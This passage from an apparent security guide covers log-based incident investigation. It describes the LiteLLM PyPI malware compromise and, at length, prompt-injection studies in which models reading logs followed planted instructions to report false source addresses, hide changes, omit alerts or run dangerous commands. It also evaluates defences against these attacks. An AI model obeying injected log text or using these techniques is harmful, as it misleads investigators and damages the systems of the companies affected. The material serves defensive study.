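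The company can compare independent counts to detect events that the software never logged. If the provider billed 1,240 model calls for a day and the gateway logged 1,212, the team needs to explain the other 28. Software faults can also cause such gaps. In 2025, a researcher reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without creating the expected audit log entry, and Microsoft fixed the fault.

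#### The LiteLLM compromise

The component that writes the logs can be compromised. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used LLM gateway, to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The versions were 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the breach to Trivy, a security scanner in the project's build process that attackers had compromised earlier.

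Both versions contained malicious code in `proxy_server.py`, part of the gateway. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm[.]cloud`, a domain an analyst could easily mistake for the vendor's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the code could run even if nobody used the gateway. Datadog Security Labs found that the code installed a background service that checked another server for more programs to run.

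LiteLLM and PyPI differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. If the upload was at 10:39, PyPI's figure puts the quarantine at 13:11, but a scanning script on LiteLLM's page searches only up to 12:44 by default. An investigator should search up to 16:00, the end of the wider period LiteLLM gives for possible exposure.

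The official Docker image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. PyPI recommends pinning versions with hashes and waiting a few days before installing new releases, except for urgent security fixes.

LiteLLM's statement describes stolen credentials and does not report altered logs. But code inside a gateway could read every prompt that passes through and change what the gateway records. Before relying on the gateway's log, a company that ran an affected version should check it against the provider's records and the application's log. The company should also search its proxy and DNS logs for the attackers' domains. A gateway normally contacts only a few model providers, so a firewall rule that allowed only those hosts would have blocked the upload before anyone knew the package was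 malicious.

### Injected instructions in the logs

Even an unaltered log can mislead an investigation when an AI system reads it, because outsiders choose some of the text in ordinary security logs, such as the page they request or the user name they try. PointGuard AI describes a since-fixed flaw in OpenClaw that let anyone who could connect write long text into logs the agent might later read.

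LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* demonstrates the attack on a web server's log, a remote-login log and a Windows logon event. In each case, the model followed instructions in the record to report a false source address and not to mention the change. In the Windows case, the model also named the payroll department's computer as the source, which could send an investigator to the wrong machine. These are single demonstrations with unnamed models, but three papers from 2026 measure the problem on a larger scale.

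#### Cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to find and fix faults. The benchmark has 32 logs or error reports with injected commands and 10 harmless ones. Many of the injected commands look like ordinary repair steps, with references to invented company procedures. Eight models read each item five times, and the test software intercepted their commands instead of running them.

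In the table, the first two results columns give the share of trials in which the model's first dangerous command copied the injected one. The other two give the share with any dangerous command.

| Model | Injected command, agent may make repairs | Injected command, agent told only to report | Any dangerous command, attacked logs | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
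| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The last two columns cover the case where the agent is allowed to make repairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was no more likely to issue a dangerous command after reading an attacked log than after reading a harmless one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied an injected command, but the attacked logs still seem to have influenced it, since it issued dangerous commands of its own only after reading them.

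The most effective measure Shah tested was telling the agent to report its findings and not carry out repairs. Microsoft's commercial filter detected 1 of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, although both caught the same text outside a log. Amazon's filter does not inspect tool results. Shah also recommends read-only tools, human approval for changes and checks on each command, but did not test these as complete defences. Shah used handwritten attacks and identified dangerous commands with simple text patterns.

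#### Network logs

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models against attacks meant to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output. The test used 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them with injected text. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and up to 88.2%. Splitting an instruction across several entries worked 76.4% of the time, and a filter that checks one entry at a time would miss it.

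Combining input filtering, stricter prompts and output checks reduced the share of successful attacks to 8.4%. This is a large improvement, but an attacker may be able to try thousands of injections.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), another study of security logs, shows how averages can hide the greatest risk. The study had GPT-4o-mini classify synthetic logs, summarise them or suggest a response. It tested each task with four attack styles and four levels of defence, using 120 malicious entries for each combination.

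| Defence | Average success | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 96% |
| Labels marking log fields as untrusted | 17.3% | 75% |
| Labels and a keyword filter | 13.2% | 35% |
| Labels and a fixed set of possible answers | 11.8% | 38% |

The averages include attacks that almost never worked, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, and an attacker would choose a better one. The most successful attack used fake formatting that appeared to end the log and give a verdict, and it worked best on summaries. In the undefended test, the fake formatting never made the model call an entry harmless outright. But 96% of the summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed them.

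#### Using a model to read the logs

Investigators should take facts such as addresses, times and counts from ordinary queries, because models that read logs can make unsupported claims even without an attack, as Yun and colleagues found.

If a model summarises the log, software can check the summary against the records. The software should compare each source address in the summary with the log's source-address field, not with the whole entry, because in LevelBlue's examples the false address also appears in the injected text. It should also check that the summary covers every alert, since many successful attacks made the model leave alerts out. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite specific fields whenever it concludes that an event is harmless. A person can then check whether the evidence in those fields came from the company's own system or from the attacker's text.
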